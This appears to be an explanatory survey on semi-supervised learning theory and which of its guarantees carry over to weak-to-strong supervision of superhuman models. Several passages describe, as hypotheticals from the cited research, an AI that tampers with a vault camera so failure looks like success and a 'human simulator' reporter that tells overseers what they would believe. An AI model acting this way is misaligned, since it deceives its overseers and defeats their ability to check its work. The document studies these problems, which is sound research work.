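# Which lessons of semi-supervised learning transfer to supervising superhuman models

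## The two settings: learning from a few labels, and supervising a model nobody can grade

Semi-supervised learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model on a small set of examples with known answers, called labels, and a much larger set without them. Researchers developed it because raw data are usually easy to collect but take a lot of work to label. Anyone can download thousands of film reviews, but somebody has to read each one to record whether the reviewer liked the film.

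AI safety researchers have since taken an interest in these methods for another reason. They expect AI systems to do work that people cannot reliably grade, which would leave few trusted labels or none. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and expected many semi-supervised methods to apply to it. Whether they do depends on what the methods assume, and the two settings differ in more than the number of labels.

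### Learning from a few labels

In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) trained a model to sort IMDb film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, using 20 labelled reviews and leaving the rest unlabelled. The 20 are the seed labels, the small trusted set from which classical semi-supervised learning starts. The unlabelled reviews show which words tend to occur together. If "gripping" often appears alongside "superb", and the seed labels mark reviews containing "superb" as favourable, a model can infer that "gripping" is probably praise too.

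That guess rests on an assumed link between the inputs and the labels, without which unlabelled data don't help. Grandvalet and Bengio's *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* points out that unlabelled examples have no effect on ordinary maximum-likelihood training of a classifier. An example whose label could be anything contributes the summed probability of all possible labels, which is one whatever the model predicts. The usual choice is the cluster assumption, that inputs form groups whose members share a label, so class boundaries run through regions with few inputs. For the reviews, this means that enthusiastic ones resemble each other more than they resemble hostile ones, and that few fall in between.

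The main methods put this idea, or a close relative of it, to work in different ways.

In pseudo-labelling, the model labels an unlabelled review and then trains on that label. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) used the class to which the model assigned the highest probability, and recomputed it at every update. He raised the weight of these pseudo-labels slowly so that poor early guesses did little damage. Some versions use a pseudo-label only when its probability exceeds a threshold.

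Entropy minimization penalises hesitation directly. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is: a 50/50 verdict on a review has an entropy of 0.69 (in natural logarithms), a 95/5 verdict about 0.20. Training then minimises

error on the seed labels + λ × average entropy on the unlabelled reviews,

where λ sets how much the second term counts. The model can lower the penalty by moving its class boundary to where there are few reviews, since reviews near the boundary are the ones it hesitates over. Lee argued that pseudo-labelling has the same effect. The confidence loss, an added training term that rewards a student model for being confident in its own predictions even against its teacher's label, is a close relative.

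Consistency training trains a model to give the same answer when its input changes in a way that should not matter. Xie and colleagues paraphrased reviews by translating them into French and back into English, then penalised the model when its predictions for the original and the paraphrase differed. The paraphrase has to preserve the true label, or the penalty pushes the model to give the same label to reviews whose true labels differ. If paraphrases do preserve it, labels can spread through a graph in which each review is a point and a line joins two reviews whenever paraphrasing can turn one into the other. A single seed label then settles every review connected to it by a chain of lines, while a group without a seed label stays undecided.

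Co-training uses two descriptions of each example. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) described each university web page by the words on it and by the words in links pointing to it. "Research interests" on a page suggests a faculty member's home page, and so does "my advisor" in a link to it. A separate classifier learns from each description, and each classifier supplies labels for the other. The analysis assumes that either description would be enough to classify a page, given enough labels. Its main guarantee also requires the two descriptions to be independent once the class is known. A review's headline and text might serve as two such descriptions, but their independence is doubtful because one person writes both.

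The standard experiments in this field also provide well-matched unlabelled data and a large set of labels for tuning, and practice may provide neither. Researchers usually take a fully labelled dataset and hide most of the labels, so the unlabelled examples come from the same classes as the labelled ones. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where this fails, in which someone who wants to tell ten people's faces apart adds a large collection of face photographs, almost none of which show any of the ten. The paper also objects to the number of true labels that researchers kept back for choosing settings such as the learning rate. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, many papers trained on 1,000 labels and tuned on roughly 7,000 others, which a practitioner would simply have used for training.

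### Work that people cannot grade

Developers steer today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the kinds they rate highly. This depends on raters being able to tell good work from bad. Burns and colleagues gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A rater cannot reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended or is safe to run. Buying a few more labels, the classical remedy, would not help much here, because additional raters of the same ability would tend to miss the same things.

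The supervision problem concerns work that has no mechanical check or score for success, such as judging whether a research plan is promising or whether a model's account of its own code is honest. Even very difficult work can have such a check. When a mathematician or a model writes a proof in a formal language, a proof checker can verify every step, however long or ingenious the proof is, and training can use the checker's verdicts as labels. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind, but that is usually much less work than following the argument. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) uses the term "outcome-gradable" to distinguish research problems where a score measures success from those that lack one.

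Labels for such work can still come from three sources. A weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, can grade the work imperfectly. The model can label the examples itself, which is the main form of label-free training. Label-free training means training or steering a model on a task without outside labels for that task, and researchers also call it unsupervised elicitation when the aim is to bring out what the model already knows. Finally, people can label only the easy examples, where they are reliable, and hope that good performance extends to the hard ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalization.

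A weaker judge's mistakes are unlikely to be random. Suppose a judge of film reviews mislabels one in ten by accident. These errors follow no pattern, so a model trained on many such labels can still find the right rule. A judge who takes sarcasm literally may also mislabel one in ten, but these errors are systematic, meaning they follow a pattern that the model can learn along with everything else.

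In the extreme case, the model learns to predict the judge's answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imagined vault, where an AI system protects a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. The owners see only a camera feed, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera looks like success. They train a reporter, an added part of the system, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Its training uses simple scenes in which the owners are sure of the answer.

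Two different reporters would do well in that training. A "direct translator" reports what the system has worked out about the room. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only where a person would be fooled, which doesn't happen in the simple scenes, so training on those scenes does not favor the honest direct translator. If the owners mislabel some of the training scenes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistakes.

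### Weak-to-strong training as a stand-in

Researchers cannot score a method on work that nobody can grade, so they study a substitute in which a weak model takes the human's place. In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model, the student, learns from the labels of a less capable one, the teacher. Burns and colleagues laid out the procedure in three steps. First, they fine-tuned a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. Next, they fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the larger model on true labels to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision, and called that result the ceiling. Wen, Qiu and colleagues still use this procedure, with a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion.

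The student could copy the teacher, including its errors. The hope is that the student, a large pretrained model, already represents the concept, so imperfect labels only need to identify which concept is meant.

The usual score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student is 75% accurate and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 15/20 = 0.75. The student has recovered three quarters of the accuracy that better labels would have added. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0.

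In the example, a PGR of 1 would still leave the student wrong on one question in five, because the ceiling is only 80%. PGR is also sensitive to small changes in student accuracy when the teacher and ceiling are close. With a teacher at 78% and the same ceiling, one percentage point of student accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. Nobody can compute PGR for the tasks that motivate the research, because measuring the ceiling requires true labels.

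Burns and colleagues named two further differences between their experiments and the real problem, both of which could make the results look too good. First, large language models learn from human writing and will probably become very good at predicting human judgments, whereas the student models in the experiments had no comparable practice in predicting small models' mistakes. Imitating the supervisor may therefore be much easier when the supervisor is a person. Second, the pretraining data contained people's answers to questions like those in the tests. Superhuman knowledge may never appear in the data in that form, and may be harder to elicit.

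### What changes when the labels go

Seed labels supply correct answers and also specify the task. A collection of film reviews can be divided by verdict, genre, length, or whether the writer is a professional critic. Twenty labelled verdicts rule out most of the alternatives to dividing by verdict. Without them, the result depends on salience, meaning how readily a model picks up a feature or concept when the training signal does not single one out.

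This difficulty is older than language models. Grandvalet and Bengio wanted to sort photographs of faces by expression, but their collection held several pictures of each person. They suggested that methods relying on nearby images would probably group the pictures by person instead. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) deliberately built an impossible task from pairs of poems in which the "better" poem is always the one that mentions the sun. A model told only to pick the better poem has no way to discover such an idiosyncratic preference.

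Label-free methods for language models normally include a written instruction, which can narrow the question but may not outweigh a more prominent feature. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argued that the usual test datasets hide this risk. They often contain no feature more prominent than truth, hold equal numbers of true and false examples, and include only questions that the model can answer definitely. The table compares the classical assumptions with what a label-free method may face on work that people cannot grade.

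| Assumption | Classical semi-supervised learning | Label-free training on work people cannot grade |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | A few seed labels from people, extended by pseudo-labels | The model's own outputs |
| Type of label error | Seed labels correct, or wrong at random; pseudo-labels may be wrong | Often systematic, following whatever concept the model has picked up |
| Structure of inputs | Groups match the classes; labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same source | Groups may reflect something else; one class may be rare, and some questions may have no definite answer |
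| Task fixed in advance? | Yes, by the seed labels | Only as far as an instruction fixes it |
| Wanted concept the most salient? | Helpful, but seed labels can correct for it | Needed, unless an instruction or constraint singles the concept out |
| Held-out true labels for tuning? | Yes, often more than for training | None for the real task |

Weak-to-strong training falls between the two columns. The teacher's labels do indicate a task, but they carry the teacher's systematic errors.

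The last row is easy to overlook because the experiments do have true labels. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true labels many times during development, though they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Canavan and colleagues tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. An unsupervised probe can separate two groups of statements without indicating which group is true, so they chose whichever assignment scored better. That is reasonable in a study of what a model represents, but someone using the method on work nobody can grade would need another way to decide which group is true.

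The evidence on what carries over comes from theorems, experiments with hidden labels, and stress tests. Theorems establish what follows from a stated condition, such as clustered inputs or, for weak-to-strong training, expansion (roughly, that wrongly labelled or unlabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours). It is often hard to test whether a particular model and dataset meet the condition. Experiments that hide the true labels during training and use them only for scoring can show that a method works on tasks people can grade. Applying the result to tasks nobody can grade requires a further argument that the two kinds of task are alike in the respects that matter. Stress tests deliberately remove a convenient property, for example by adding a misleading feature. One clear failure refutes a general claim that a method is reliable, but a pass covers only the difficulties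 the designers included.

When nobody can grade the work, agreement between models is one of the few signals left. Agreement is strong evidence that an answer is correct if the models err independently, but much weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure whether models share errors only on questions whose answers are already known.

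## Theory of learning with few labels: what the theorems promise and what they require

In the classical theorems on semi-supervised learning, the learner uses unlabelled examples to rule out possible labellings and seed labels to choose among the rest. A few seed labels are enough when the unlabelled data leave only a few candidates, and how many they leave depends on the assumed relationship between inputs and labels.

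### Naming the clusters

Suppose film reviews form two clusters, one favourable and one unfavourable, and there are enough unlabelled reviews to locate both. The arrangement of the reviews doesn't indicate which cluster is which, so two namings remain. Each seed label is a vote for one of them. Say each seed votes for the right naming with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The occasional wrong vote might come from a slip by the labeller, or from a favourable review that happens to sit among the unfavourable ones. A majority of five seeds picks the wrong naming only if at least three are wrong, which has probability

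10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

| Number of seeds | Chance of the wrong naming |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (a coin toss) |
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% |
| 7 | 0.27% |
| 9 | 0.09% |

Each extra pair of labelled seeds cuts the risk of choosing the wrong naming to about a third of its previous value. Castelli and Cover proved in the 1990s that this risk falls exponentially with the number of labels whenever the data come from a mixture of two distributions, one per class, that unlabelled data can identify. Labels cannot remove the error caused by any overlap between the distributions. If one review in ten lies on the wrong side of the best boundary, the right naming is wrong on 10% of reviews and the wrong naming on 90%. Five seeds bring the expected error down to 10.7%, and further seeds can reduce only the 0.7 points above the 10% minimum.

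The theorem also needs a great deal of unlabelled data. *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) gives a form in which eⁿ/m must tend to zero, where n is the number of labelled examples and m the number of unlabelled ones. Each additional label therefore requires more than 2.7 times as many unlabelled examples, or errors in locating the clusters may outweigh errors in assigning them to classes. Castelli and Cover also analysed a case where the learner knows which distribution belongs to which class and lacks only the proportions. Labelled and unlabelled examples then improve the estimate at the same rate, so the exponential advantage of labels comes from their role in matching distributions to classes.

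The table holds only if errors in the seeds are independent. Suppose one person labels all of them, and there is a 10% chance that this person has reversed the rating scale. Each seed is still right with probability 0.9, but the seeds are now all right or all wrong together, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time however many seeds there are. More seeds can even make matters worse. If sarcastic reviews form a third cluster and the labeller takes sarcasm literally, every seed in that cluster is wrong, and each new one adds to the apparent evidence for the wrong name for the cluster.

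If each of k clusters has a different class, there are k! ways to match classes to clusters, which is 6 for three clusters and 3,628,800 for ten. Nine correctly labeled examples from nine different clusters are enough to determine the class of all ten. But labeled examples drawn at random will miss some clusters. Blum and Mitchell gave a formula for the share of new examples that fall in a cluster without a label. For ten equally large clusters and 20 randomly drawn labeled examples, that share is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

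### Growing a classifier from a weak hint

Blum and Mitchell's co-training theorem uses the two descriptions of each web page instead of clusters. It starts from a weakly useful predictor, which is a rule based on one description. The rule must apply to a reasonable share of pages, and those pages must be noticeably more likely than average to belong to the class. Their example is the word "handouts", which suggests that a page is the home page of a university course.

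"Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training" used a set of web pages of which 22% were course home pages. Suppose "handouts" appears on 10% of all pages and 60% of those are course pages. Labelling pages by this word alone would miss 73% of the course pages and wrongly flag 5% of the others. But a second classifier can learn from these labels using only the words in links to each page. If the words on a page and the words in its links are independent once the class is fixed, course pages without "handouts" have the same kinds of links as those with it. The rule's mistakes then act as random noise for the link classifier. If the class of link rules is learnable under random noise, it remains learnable here as long as the two error rates add up to less than one, and in this case they add up to 0.78. The link classifier can therefore reach any desired accuracy with enough unlabelled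 pages, and labelled pages are needed only to find the initial rule.

Choosing the rule that best matches the noisy labels can still go wrong. In the example, the rule "no page is a course page" differs from the "handouts" labels on 10% of pages, while the correct classification differs from them on 20%. Blum and Mitchell's proof avoids this error by giving the two classes equal weight. Their experimental results were also sensitive to how many positive and negative pages each classifier labelled per round. With 12 labelled pages and a pool of unlabelled ones, co-training roughly halved the error of the classifier that read the pages and of the one that combined both descriptions, but it improved the link classifier less.

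Blum and Mitchell showed that the co-training result does not require the two descriptions to always point to the same class. If they agree on 80% of pages, split evenly between the two classes, and the disagreements are also evenly split, the hint keeps 60% of its strength when it passes from one description to the other. Independence is harder to give up, and it is a very strong condition because it leaves only four classifications on which the two descriptions always agree: the right one, its opposite, "everything is in the class" and "nothing is". Blum and Mitchell took this as a reason to doubt that real web pages satisfy it. Later theorems replaced independence with expansion. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) used expansion to generalize the co-training result to students of weaker teachers.

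### Counting the candidates

*A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, by Balcan and Blum, gives a more general account. The user states an assumption as a compatibility score, which measures how well a candidate rule fits the inputs without using their labels. A rule's unlabelled error rate is the average amount by which this score falls below its maximum. Under the cluster assumption, it could be the share of reviews close to the rule's boundary. In co-training, it is the share of pages on which the two classifiers disagree.

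Their simplest theorem covers a finite list of candidate rules that includes the right one, with the right one perfectly compatible. To reach an error of at most ε, with a probability of at most δ of failing to do so, it is enough to have

(1/ε) × [ln(number of rules with unlabelled error at most ε) + ln(2/δ)] labels.

The same formula, with the full list in place of the compatible rules, gives a sufficient number of unlabelled examples. With a million candidate rules and both ε and δ set to 5%, about 350 unlabelled reviews suffice to screen the rules. If all the rules survive the screening, the formula gives about 350 labels as well, but if only four survive, it gives 102.

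A hundred labels is a lot for choosing among four rules, but the formula has to allow for rules that differ on only about 5% of examples, in which case 19 labels in 20 don't help to choose between them. Far fewer labels are enough when the remaining rules disagree on many examples. Under the independence condition of co-training, Balcan and Blum discarded the two constant rules, which left one rule close to the correct classification and another that gives the opposite answer to the first on every example. If the better of the two is 99% accurate, a single correct label identifies it with probability at least 0.99.

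Castelli and Cover's mixture model is the extreme case in this framework, because it leaves only two candidates before anyone looks at a label. Balcan and Blum considered the model too strong an assumption for most real data, where one might want to sort the same documents in several plausible ways.

Balcan and Blum's analysis also reveals a problem with training objectives that add error on the seeds to λ times a penalty on the unlabelled data, as entropy minimization does. Suppose one rule is perfectly compatible but wrong half the time, and another has an unlabelled error of 0.5 but is wrong only 10% of the time. All the other rules have an unlabelled error of 0.6, and some fit the seeds perfectly by luck. The second rule is the best choice, but no value of λ selects it. When λ is below 1, the lucky rules score better, and when λ is above 0.8, the perfectly compatible rule does. Their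 remedy was to penalise a rule according to how many others are at least as compatible. The plain sum can still work under suitable assumptions, but it has no general guarantee.

### Without an assumption, the saving is small

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál studied how much unlabelled data helps without assuming anything about how labels relate to inputs. They gave the learner complete knowledge of the input distribution, which amounts to unlimited unlabelled data, and worked out how many labels it would still need.

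Their simplest task is to find a cut-off on a line, with one class on each side. After a few labels, the cut-off must lie in the gap between the nearest labelled points of the two classes. A learner without unlabelled data can place its guess at one end of the gap. A learner that knows the distribution can place its guess so that half the examples in the gap fall on each side, which halves the worst possible error. For 5% error and a 5% chance of failure, their bounds give about 60 labels for the first learner and 37 for the second. The ratio between these label counts approaches two at very small error and failure rates, and no method that uses unlabelled data can do much better.

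This result holds even when the examples form clusters. Stretching the crowded parts of the line until the examples are evenly spread removes the clusters, but the line still has a cut-off, and finding it takes as many labels as before. Clusters help only if there is some reason to expect the cut-off to fall between them.

The proof covers cut-offs and unions of intervals on a line, when the inputs have a smooth distribution. Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that the same holds much more widely, but later authors have been more cautious about the size of the saving. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) points out that the result does not address how the factor depends on the complexity of the rules, or cover distributions under which a short list of rules approximates all the others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail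 and colleagues, 2026) notes that the constant can be large when the data have many dimensions, as text does. So the factor of two should not be read as an estimate for language models.

Making an assumption is risky too, because a plausible one can fail on simple data. Ben-David and colleagues considered two classes that follow bell curves centred at 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The combined data have a single peak at 1, where the best boundary lies, so a method that looks for a sparse region will avoid the right answer. The data still satisfy the mixture assumption, and a method that fits two such curves could find the boundary. In a second example the data have two peaks, but cutting at the lowest point between them raises the error from about 17% to 21%.

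Balcan and Blum also showed that if screening removes the right rule and everything close to it, the learner can choose only among bad rules, no matter how many labels it has. As a safeguard, they proposed considering the rules in two orders at once, one based on compatibility and one fixed in advance. A wrong assumption then requires few extra labels, but only because the learner can use the labels to detect that the compatible rules are failing.

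### Choosing among several groupings

The two-cluster example assumed that the clusters were agreed on and only their names were missing. But a collection of factual statements could be divided into true and false, pleasant and unpleasant, or what most people believe and what they don't. The names can be assigned in two ways for each division, so these three divisions give six candidate labelings, and the seeds have to determine the grouping as well as the names.

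A seed can tell two candidate groupings apart only if they disagree on it. Many seeds therefore can't separate truth from popular belief or sentiment. "Vaccination eradicated smallpox" is true, widely believed and pleasant, so labelling it "true" fits all three groupings. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is true and widely believed but unpleasant, so the same label counts against the grouping by sentiment. Separating truth from popular belief requires a statement on which they differ, such as the common but mistaken idea that the colour red enrages bulls. In the two-cluster case, any seed helped because opposite namings disagree on every example.

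Suppose truth and popular belief coincide on 95% of the statements. Then 20 correctly labelled seeds drawn at random have a 36% chance of including no statement on which the two differ. It takes 90 seeds to bring that chance below 1%. If people choose only statements whose answers everybody knows, the chance is 100% however many seeds they choose. The vault owners imagined by Christiano and colleagues were in this position.

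Learning requires more labels when the labels are noisy. Ben-David and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of labels needed to tell two rules apart, counting only labels from the region where the rules disagree. If each label is right with probability 0.6, keeping the chance of choosing the wrong rule at 1% requires at least 61 labels from that region. If the region holds 5% of the statements, getting 61 such labels means labelling more than 1,200 statements drawn at random.

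The bound assumes that labels in the region are right more often than not. For truth and popular belief, the opposite is likely, because the region consists of the statements that most people get wrong. Labels from ordinary people will mostly match popular belief there, and collecting more of them adds support for the wrong grouping. A few statements on which popular opinion is known to be mistaken would help, if someone with a better way of checking labelled them. This suggests that people supervising a superhuman model should verify a few hard cases, even if each takes a lot of work, rather than many easy ones.

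To find such cases, people need some idea of which other groupings the model might use, so they can look for examples on which those groupings differ from the wanted one. Unlabelled data can help, because people can list the examples on which two candidate rules give different answers without knowing which answer is correct. The difficulty is that the model might use a grouping nobody has thought of.

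### Which guarantees lapse

Without seeds, unlabelled data cannot determine which group gets which name, or which grouping to use when several are possible. The co-training theorem needs only unlabelled data after its first step, but that step requires a hint that leans the right way. With the same unlabelled pages, a hint that leaned the other way would produce the opposite classification. A language model's pretraining, or a written instruction, could supply the hint. Qiu and colleagues argue that the supervision in label-free training does come from the pretrained model. That makes success possible, but the classical theorems do not guarantee that the hint favours truth over some related concept. Removing the labels also removes the means of checking the result. Balcan and Blum noted that if the compatibility assumption is "more of a 'hope' than a belief", validating the final rule to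 an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε further labels, or roughly 20 for an error of 5%.

The exponential decay in the table no longer holds when the seeds contain systematic errors. The co-training argument also fails if the errors on one description are related to the other description, because the second classifier can then learn the mistakes. Both problems arise when a weaker model supplies the labels because, as Lang and colleagues point out, it would get the same inputs wrong again if asked to relabel them. A student may still avoid copying the mistakes if they are hard for it to fit, but proving this requires a different kind of theorem.

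When the wanted grouping is not the dominant one, the classical guarantees weaken gradually as long as there are reliable seeds. Balcan and Blum extended their formula to a target that is only partly compatible. The number of labels needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of rules that are about as compatible as the target or more so. If there are a thousand such rules, about 212 labels suffice for 5% error with a 5% chance of failure. The theorem also requires more unlabelled data and assumes that the target remains among the candidates. With no labels, a learner that maximises compatibility fails if even one rival is more compatible than the target, because it will choose that rival.

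## Theory of a strong model trained by a weaker one

In the co-training theorem, one classifier can learn from another's mistaken labels because the mistakes look random to it, but a weaker model's mistakes usually don't look random to its student. Later theorems replace this independence assumption with the requirements that mislabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours and that the student give neighbours the same label. A student that copied a mistake would then contradict many of the teacher's correct labels nearby, so it fits the teacher's labels better by correcting the mistake.

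### Correcting labels through their neighbours

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proves such a theorem for self-training, the classical method in which a model trains on pseudo-labels from an earlier model. Two inputs count as neighbours if small changes, such as paraphrasing a film review, can turn both into the same input. A class has expansion c if every sufficiently small set of its examples has a neighbourhood at least c times as large, where a set's size is how often its examples occur.

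Suppose the earlier model mislabels 10% of the reviews in each class, and c is 6. The neighbourhood of the mislabelled favourable reviews then covers at least 60% of the favourable class, so at least 50% of the class is correctly labelled neighbours. A student that repeats all the mistakes and gives neighbours the same label must also be wrong on those neighbours, so it disagrees with at least 50% of the pseudo-labels in the class, compared with 10% for a student that gets the whole class right.

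The theorem turns this comparison into a bound:

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ,

where μ is the share of examples that a small change can move into another class. In the example the bound is 4% if paraphrasing never changes the true label, and 5.2% if it can do so for one review in 200. The theorem requires c to exceed 3 and the pseudo-label error to stay below a third in every class. A companion theorem needs no pseudo-labels, but it recovers the classes without their names.

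Two reviews in a real dataset are hardly ever paraphrases of each other. The theorem therefore covers all the reviews people might write, and relies on the network to generalize from those in its training data. Wei and colleagues illustrated this by searching everything an image generator could produce. They found close, correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images, while the nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away.

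The guarantee is hard to use as it stands. Its standard is strict, because a single neighbour with a different prediction counts against the student. The training objective also contains c, whose value nobody knows in advance.

### From self-training to a weaker teacher

Lang and colleagues adapted the argument to teachers that are much weaker than the student and may leave most examples unlabelled. Their teacher was a crude rule that labels a film review favourable if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and unfavourable if the reverse is true. Otherwise it gives no label. The rule labels only 6% of the IMDb reviews. Among those, it mislabels 11% of the unfavourable reviews and 33% of the favourable ones.

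The rule mislabels a review that describes watching a film as "an incredible burden", but it would correctly label the same complaint worded as "a horrible burden". A student that responds to the meaning gives both versions the same label, so it cannot agree with the rule on both.

A student that only counts words can avoid this conflict by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible". In the experiment, such a student reproduced every label, including the wrong ones, and reached 50.1% accuracy over all the reviews. The other student was a linear classifier that used the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into vectors reflecting its meaning. This student reached 81.8% when trained on the rule's labels and 89.4% when trained on true labels.

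Lang and colleagues also relaxed the consistency requirement. Their student has to be robust only on average, giving most examples the same label as most of their neighbours. If an example's label differs from those of 2% of its neighbours on average, then at most 20% of examples can have a different label from more than 10% of their neighbours. This weaker requirement means that expansion must not depend on a few rare paraphrases, because the student could get those wrong.

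A theory needs to explain why the student corrects some of the teacher's mistakes, which the paper calls pseudolabel correction, and why it does well where the teacher gave no label, which the paper calls coverage expansion.

For correction, take one true class and the reviews in it that the teacher labels. Let a be the teacher's error, e the share on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and r the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student corrects. With two possible labels, every disagreement is either a correction or a new mistake. The new mistakes amount to e − ra, and the mistakes that the student copies amount to (1 − r)a. Adding them gives

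student's error = e + a(1 − 2r).

The student therefore beats its teacher if r is larger than e/(2a). Expansion supplies a minimum for r. Here c runs from correct labels to mistakes: if the student gets 90% of the correctly labelled reviews right, then at least c × 90% of the teacher's mistakes are neighbours of those reviews. A fully robust student must get these right too. Putting this minimum into the equation gives the paper's bound with its robustness terms set to zero:

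student's error ≤ (e − a(2c′ − 1)) / (1 − 2c′a), where c′ = c / (1 − a + ca).

If the two descriptions in co-training are independent, c is 1 and the formula reduces to Blum and Mitchell's. The table gives the measurements for the SentenceBERT student. The rows for disagreement and student error give the worst result of five training runs.

| | Unfavourable reviews | Favourable reviews |
|---|---|---|
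| Teacher's error (a) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher (e) | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Expansion (c) | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's measured error | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Bound where the teacher gave no label | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Measured error where the teacher gave no label | 0.16 | 0.29 |

On unfavourable reviews, the student had to correct more than 55% of the rule's mistakes to beat it, and the measured expansion implies that it corrects at least 82%. On favourable reviews, it had to correct more than 44%, but expansion implies only that it corrects at least 37%. The bound on the student's error there is higher than the rule's error, so it does not guarantee that the student beats the rule, and the worst run was slightly less accurate than the rule. The five runs averaged two percentage points better than the rule, but they varied by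 more than that.

Coverage expansion follows from similar reasoning. If the student misjudges an unlabelled review, it will also misjudge that review's neighbours, some of which have correct labels that it is trained to fit. The bounds for unlabelled reviews are looser, but both are well below the 0.5 of random guessing. They matter because the rule leaves 94% of the reviews unlabelled.

The theory requires the teacher's error to stay below one half in each class because training on mostly wrong labels favours a student that gets the class wrong over one that gets it right. If the teacher mislabels 60% of favourable reviews, for example, a student that classifies all of them correctly disagrees with 60% of the labels, while one that misclassifies all of them disagrees with only 40%.

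These measurements cover only one rule, one dataset and two classes. The bounds also exclude examples on which the student was not robust. Finding the exact value of c is computationally hard, so Lang and colleagues used the lowest value among the few students they had trained. Other students might give a lower value.

Checking the condition also required true labels. The researchers needed them to separate the teacher's mistakes from its correct labels, and they used a classifier trained on true labels to discard paraphrases that had changed the label. Someone supervising work that nobody can grade could measure e, but not a or c. The theorem can explain why a student improved on its teacher in an experiment, but nobody can use it to confirm that a student is accurate when the true labels are unknown.

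### When the teacher is wrong about a whole topic

Suppose the teacher labels statements as true or false on the assumption that heavy objects always fall faster than light ones. It will accept the false statement that a hammer dropped on the Moon lands before a feather. It will also accept every paraphrase, since each makes the same claim, so the mistake has no correctly labelled neighbours.

If none of the teacher's mistakes have correctly labelled neighbours, c is zero and the bound becomes e + a. A student can then agree with the teacher everywhere, treat all neighbours alike and keep every error. The guarantee can also be lost when only some mistakes lack such neighbours. If half of them do, c cannot exceed 0.5. With the teacher's error and the disagreement measured on unfavourable reviews, the bound would rise from 0.05 to 0.13, which is higher than the teacher's error.

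A teacher that is wrong about everything in a small topic may still have a low average error rate over the whole class. The theorem also applies to smaller groups of examples that share a true label, and a group made up of that topic would violate the requirement that fewer than half of the teacher's labels be wrong.

Wider neighbourhoods might help, and the theorem allows any definition of neighbour, including closeness in the student's internal representation. A pretrained student might represent the hammer statement as similar to other false claims about physics, some of which the teacher labels correctly. This makes precise the hope that the student already represents the right concept.

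A human simulator would defeat that hope, because it is right and wrong exactly where the teacher is. If it also gives neighbouring inputs the same label, then no input the teacher mislabels can neighbour one it labels correctly, and c must be zero. A positive c therefore assumes that the student cannot learn such a simulator. That assumption is doubtful when the supervisor is a person, for the reason Burns and colleagues gave about learning from human writing.

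### Easy features that lead to hard ones

Expansion requires mistakes to have correctly labelled neighbours, but it does not explain why they would. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) proposes an explanation. It assumes that some features of an input are easy enough for the teacher to use, while only the student can use the hard ones. Inputs with both kinds of feature let the student learn the hard ones.

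A teacher might recognise the word "superb" as praise but not a reviewer's remark that the audience stayed until the end of the credits. Some reviews contain both. The teacher labels these correctly because of "superb", and the student can learn from them that the remark is also a sign of a good review. The student can then judge reviews that contain only the remark. Overlap density is the share of examples with both easy features, like "superb", and hard ones, like the remark. The effective amount of training data for learning the hard features is the number of these overlap examples, which may be far smaller than the dataset.

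Shin and colleagues derived a bound from Lang and colleagues' framework, with expansion running from correctly labelled overlap examples to mislabelled examples that have only hard features. Suppose the teacher guesses on the latter and is wrong half the time, c is 0.9, and a fully robust student disagrees with 5% of the correct labels on overlap examples. If it also disagrees with half of the teacher's guesses, its error on the hard examples is at most

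0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.145.

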